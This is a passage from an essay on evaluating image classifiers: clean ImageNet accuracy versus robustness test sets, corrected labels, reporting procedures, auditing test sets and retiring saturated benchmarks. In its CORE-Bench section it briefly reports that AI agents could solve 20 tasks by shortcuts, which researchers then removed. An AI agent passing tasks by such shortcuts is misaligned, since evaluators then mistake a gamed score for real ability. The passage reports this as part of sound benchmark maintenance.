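For the third premise, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on a panel of LEDs, and a self-driving car should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but a single mistake can kill someone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers have reasons to make their systems partly robust but few to prepare for events outside past experience. Taori and colleagues add a medical example. When researchers tried to deploy a network that detects diabetes from pictures of the retina, its accuracy in the laboratory was a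 poor predictor of its performance in practice.

The fourth premise concerns who works on safety. In a comment for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks explains that the 2021 paper was meant for machine learning researchers in general. He thinks over a third of them should work on safety, and he wants to offer them problems that can build up such a community step by step. A robustness test set suits this purpose because a newcomer can download it and try to beat the best score.

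This is also the weakest premise, because work aimed at doing well on a test doesn't always help outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They apply it to the objectives people give AI systems, but it also applies to leaderboards.

Robustness scores can rise quickly, as they have on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues found that, among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They compare this with Swag, a language test whose builders, like ImageNet-A's, used models to filter out easy examples. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. They conclude that such filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models of the time. Robustness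 to one shift also often does not carry over to another. Moving effort to robustness would therefore help most if the tests resembled the conditions of use and changed over time.

Neither Taori and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues propose abolishing clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues ask for robustness measures that correct for clean accuracy and for tests of robust models on natural shifts. They don't want their results to end research on synthetic shifts, and they warn that even perfect scores on the shifts they tested would leave other shifts unsolved. Hendrycks and colleagues want to add new tests to the existing ones, and they prefer "wild" shifts, which cause large losses of accuracy, to mild ones.

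### Rival proposals

The best reason to replace the clean score is that readers will keep comparing models by tenths of a point as long as papers lead with it. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a Meta network for images and video, comes close to replacing it. Its abstract leads with 86.6 for "average zero-shot ImageNet robustness" and gives no separate clean accuracy. But a single average has a drawback, because two models can have the same average when one is much better at drawings and the other at photographs of household objects.

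*DINOv3* (2025) reports both clean accuracy and robustness. The researchers trained a simple classifier on ImageNet's training images, chose its settings with the validation images, and then ran it unchanged on ImageNetV2, the corrected labels from 2020, ImageNet-C and four other robustness test sets. On the original validation labels, DINOv3 came last of three models, 0.7 to 0.9 points behind SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The three were practically equal on ImageNetV2 and the corrected labels, and DINOv3 came first on ImageNet-C.

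Volkov and colleagues want to keep ImageNet and repair its labels. Their best reason is that many robustness test sets reuse ImageNet's pictures or classes, so researchers who switch to those sets keep some of its problems. They also want benchmark builders to keep correcting their benchmarks instead of treating them as finished after one pass.

ReImageNet's repaired annotations allow new tests on the old pictures. They include a box around each labelled object, so the researchers could cut out 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one annotated object. EVA-02 scored 91.4% on whole pictures and 77.8% on the crops, while the largest SigLIP 2 model went from 89.0% to 78.9% and took the lead. Part of the fall comes from stricter scoring, since a whole picture often has several correct answers and a crop usually has one. Even with new labels, the pictures still date from 2012 or earlier, and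 the researchers warn that a cleaner benchmark could make people too confident in scores that distribution shift still limits.

Raji and colleagues doubt that any fixed dataset can measure general visual ability. They compare such datasets to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but whose last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that adding rooms would not make the museum complete. The same reasoning suggests that adding more robustness test sets would not produce a measure of general visual ability.

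One of their reasons is that every dataset reflects where its data was collected. In one analysis, 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Another reason is that whether a score is good enough depends on the task. They cite the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They therefore want benchmarks for specific, clearly described tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as audits, error analysis and separate results for different groups of people.

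Testing a network on an application's own data gives the most relevant results, but only for that application. When thousands of others will adapt a network, its developers can't collect pictures from every use. Outsiders also can't compare results from private test sets.

A further option is to stop using single-label classification as the main test. Many image networks now serve as parts of systems that answer questions about documents, find objects or estimate depth. *Perception Encoder* covers such tasks as well as ImageNet, and its main finding is that the features that worked best across them were in the network's intermediate layers, not at its output. A classification score measured at the output can therefore miss much of what makes a network useful. However, failures on broader tasks are harder to trace. A classification test isolates recognition, but if a larger system misreads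 an invoice, the fault may lie in the image network or in the language model attached to it.

These proposals mostly suit different organisations. A hospital that wants to buy a tumour detector should test it on the hospital's own samples, as Raji and colleagues propose. A laboratory that releases a general image network needs public tests that others can repeat, and here clean accuracy on corrected labels and robustness scores complement each other.

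### What a replacement would lose

Without clean accuracy, new models would be hard to compare with more than a decade of published results. This has already happened on a small scale with DINOv3. For the five smaller versions tested in *CanViT*, Meta published scores on the corrected labels from 2020, but no accuracy on the original labels and no ready-made ImageNet classifiers. The CanViT researchers had to train a classifier for each version to measure its accuracy on the original labels. Their classifiers matched or beat Meta's results on the corrected labels.

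The clean score is also a quick check during development, since one run uses 50,000 images and a full run of ImageNet-C uses 75 times as many. It also reveals mistakes in the test software, because scaling or cropping images wrongly usually lowers accuracy below the published value. Guo made this comparison for the 31 models that had a published accuracy among those held back for later checks. Each measured score came within half a point of the published value, which suggests that Guo had prepared the images correctly.

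If developers had no clean validation set, they would probably tune their models on the robustness test sets, and a high score on those sets would no longer show that a model can handle something new. DINOv3 avoided this by making all its choices on ImageNet's validation images.

Researchers also need a clean score to calculate effective robustness, which compares a model's shifted accuracy with what its clean accuracy would predict.

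### A procedure for reporting

A useful comparison of two models would contain the following:

1. Give clean accuracy on both the original and the ReImageNet labels, with a paired 95% interval for the difference.
2. Give accuracy on each natural shift separately.
3. Give effective robustness, and name the models and clean test sets behind the baseline.
4. Give accuracy on the worst group, with the number of pictures in it.
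5. Describe the training data, including any test pictures, near-copies or similar styles known to be in it.
6. Give human accuracy on the same pictures under the same scoring rule, if someone has measured it.

*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) introduces Proteus, a method that trains a network to imitate a larger one using only ImageNet's training images. The paper compares a Proteus network with a DINOv2 network of the same size and design. Both learned from the largest DINOv2 model, but using very different numbers of images.

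| | DINOv2 ViT-L | Proteus ViT-L | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 142 million | 1.2 million | |
| Clean accuracy, original labels | 86.3% | 86.2% | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.4% | 59.8% | −0.4 ± 0.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.6% | 73.9% | 0.7 ± 0.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 71.4% | 68.7% | 2.7 ± 1.5 |
| ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | 31.4 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

The margins are unpaired, because paired intervals require both networks' answers to every picture.

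Differences in how a test is run add more uncertainty. The smallest DINOv2 model scores 41.2% on ImageNet-Sketch in *DINOv2* (2023) and 40.2% in the Proteus paper, and its ImageNet-A scores differ by 0.6 points. A gap of less than a point between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust, even if the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero.

The two remaining differences are that DINOv2 is better on ImageNet-A and Proteus is better on ImageNet-C, and both hold for all three network sizes in the paper. The Proteus researchers suspect that their networks do worse on ImageNet-A because they were trained on fewer pictures. These results are a reason to choose Proteus for noisy or blurred pictures and DINOv2 for unusual photographs. An average of the three natural shifts would hide this. It puts DINOv2 ahead by 1.0 point, 0.9 of which comes from ImageNet-A.

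Because the clean accuracies are almost equal, the choice of baseline hardly affects the comparison of effective robustness. On Crabbé and colleagues' published line, a 0.1-point difference in clean accuracy changes the prediction by less than 0.2 points. ImageNet-A is the exception because its scores rise so steeply with clean accuracy. At eight points for each point of clean accuracy, the clean gap would account for about 0.8 points of DINOv2's 2.7-point lead, leaving about 1.9 points of effective robustness.

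ImageNet-A is also the only set in the table with a human accuracy figure, a rough estimate that graduate students would get about 90% right. Both networks score about 20 points lower.

Models with equal clean accuracy can have much larger differences in robustness. Before fine-tuning, CoCa has the same clean accuracy as this DINOv2 network, 86.3%, but it leads by 18 to 22 points on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. CoCa is a much larger model that learned from billions of images, probably including many drawings, so the comparison needs to describe the training data.

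The Proteus comparison has no corrected labels or groups. Volkov and colleagues publish both for another pair of models with similar clean accuracy. One is the largest SigLIP 2 model, tested zero-shot, and the other is EfficientNetV2, a supervised network. The groups below use the corrected labels and contain only pictures with a single ImageNet class.

| | Images | SigLIP 2 | EfficientNetV2 | Difference in points |
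|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 48,114 | 86.7% | 87.1% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| ReImageNet labels | 48,114 | 89.0% | 88.2% | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Five or more objects of one class | 1,931 | 89.2% | 90.1% | −0.9 ± 1.9 |
| Reflections | 228 | 93.4% | 91.2% | 2.2 ± 4.9 |
| Toys, drawings and other renditions | 410 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 6.8 ± 5.2 |
| Objects that require reading text | 284 | 96.1% | 82.0% | 14.1 ± 5.0 |

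The two models are too close to rank on the original labels, but SigLIP 2 is ahead on the corrected labels, even with the wider unpaired margin of error. Both models do worst on renditions, where SigLIP 2 leads by about seven points.

The largest difference is in another group, the objects that a model can identify only by reading text in the picture. A shop that wants to recognise packaged goods should care more about that group than about the worst one. EfficientNetV2's scores on text and renditions are also so close, and based on so few pictures, that chance could explain which is lower. It is therefore better to publish every group's score than only the lowest.

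### Checking and correcting a test set

Guo recommends three changes for test sets built from pictures that models get wrong. Before release, builders should check how many wrong labels their selection rule lets through. Developers should report accuracy on both the original and corrected labels, and maintainers should publish the corrected labels.

For the first, a builder applies the planned rule to ImageNet's validation images, with the same filter models and the same crops, and looks up the pictures it keeps in ReImageNet. Guo did this for three published rules, including ImageNet-A's. ImageNet-D is a set of computer-generated pictures, and its rule keeps only pictures that four models all get wrong. It kept 10.8% of the validation images, and 41.4% of those had a wrong label. ImageNet-Hard's rule kept 3.3%, and 53.6% of those had a wrong label. A builder who saw such numbers before release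 would know to check the remaining pictures carefully.

Such a replay can't measure the errors in the finished test set, which contains different pictures and may have been checked by hand. To measure those errors, people have to label a random sample of the pictures the builder intends to publish. If 200 labelled pictures show an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether the set needs more work.

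Guo plans to release ScreenAudit, a tool that reports the error rate from a replay and can also predict it from the share of candidate pictures that survive. The prediction has a margin of four points either way, but this margin is based on tests on ImageNet's own pictures and may not hold for others.

Correcting the labels makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Maintainers can solve this by giving each set of labels a version number and publishing every model's prediction for every image. Anyone can then score old models on the new labels without running them again, and can also calculate paired intervals. This is practical even on a large scale, since Taori and colleagues released about a billion predictions from their 204 models.

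Volkov and colleagues publish their annotations with a viewing tool that lets anyone suggest corrections. This spreads the work, but someone still needs to be responsible for the class definitions, because one wrong definition affects every picture in its class.

### CORE-Bench after saturation

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against the habit of retiring a benchmark and replacing it with a harder one as soon as accuracy stops separating the leaders. Their study of CORE-Bench Hard shows that maintaining a benchmark can be useful after scores reach the top. In this benchmark, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks with the help of a language model) receives the code and data of a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results.

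The researchers first read the records of what agents did in each task. They found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to run into these problems. The researchers corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On version 1.1, the best agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one, so accuracy was still saturated.

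Next they built a shifted test, CORE-Bench OOD, with 19 tasks mostly from fields that the original doesn't cover, such as physics and engineering. The top five of 12 agents each solved 17 to 19 tasks, which is too close to rank them. These five therefore handled the change of field, but the test is so small that even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

ImageNet's shifted test sets separated models for years, so the result doesn't carry over directly to vision. But it does show that a distribution shift alone won't give a saturated benchmark more headroom. The shifted tasks also have to be harder for current models, and there have to be enough of them.

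Other measurements still separated the agents. Two agents each missed only one task of version 1.1, but one cost about 60% less to run than the other. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% of the tasks with each of two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. When five agents repeated the tasks, they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%.

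Two image classifiers with 91% accuracy on ImageNet can differ in energy use, in which pictures they get wrong, and in how well their predicted probabilities match their success rate. Researchers can measure all three with the existing validation images.

### Deciding when to retire a test

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have little guidance on when to stop using a benchmark. Scores from benchmarks that no longer serve their purpose can exaggerate or hide what models can do, or make systems look safer than they are. The paper proposes criteria for retiring a benchmark fully or in part.

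ImageNet's original labels are no longer a sound basis for ranking the leading models, but they still work for comparing small networks, checking software and linking new results to old ones. ImageNet-R has a similar limitation for the largest models. CoCa misclassified about 1,050 ImageNet-R images in 2022, and Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 450 of the dataset's labels are wrong. Researchers should correct the labels before using the remaining errors to rank models at that level.

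What to do with a test whose scores have converged should depend on why they converged. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish tests that models have mastered from tests that merely no longer separate them. If checkers find that the remaining errors are mostly wrong labels and that the pictures still represent the task, the test has served its purpose. If models still make real mistakes but the differences between them are smaller than the margin of error, the test needs more pictures or harder ones. A test can also stop being useful well before its scores converge, as LAION-C would if developers trained on its distortions.

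Akhtar and colleagues recommend that when creators design a benchmark, they also write rules for revising, expanding and retiring it. They also suggest refreshing benchmarks regularly, because newer tests don't stay useful for long by default. Among the language benchmarks they studied, 43% of those released within the previous two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

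A decision to retire a test also has to reach the people who use it. Researchers kept reporting ImageNet validation accuracy long after the classification contest ended. A retirement notice is more likely to work if it states which uses of the test should end, which can continue, and which test should replace it for the uses that end.
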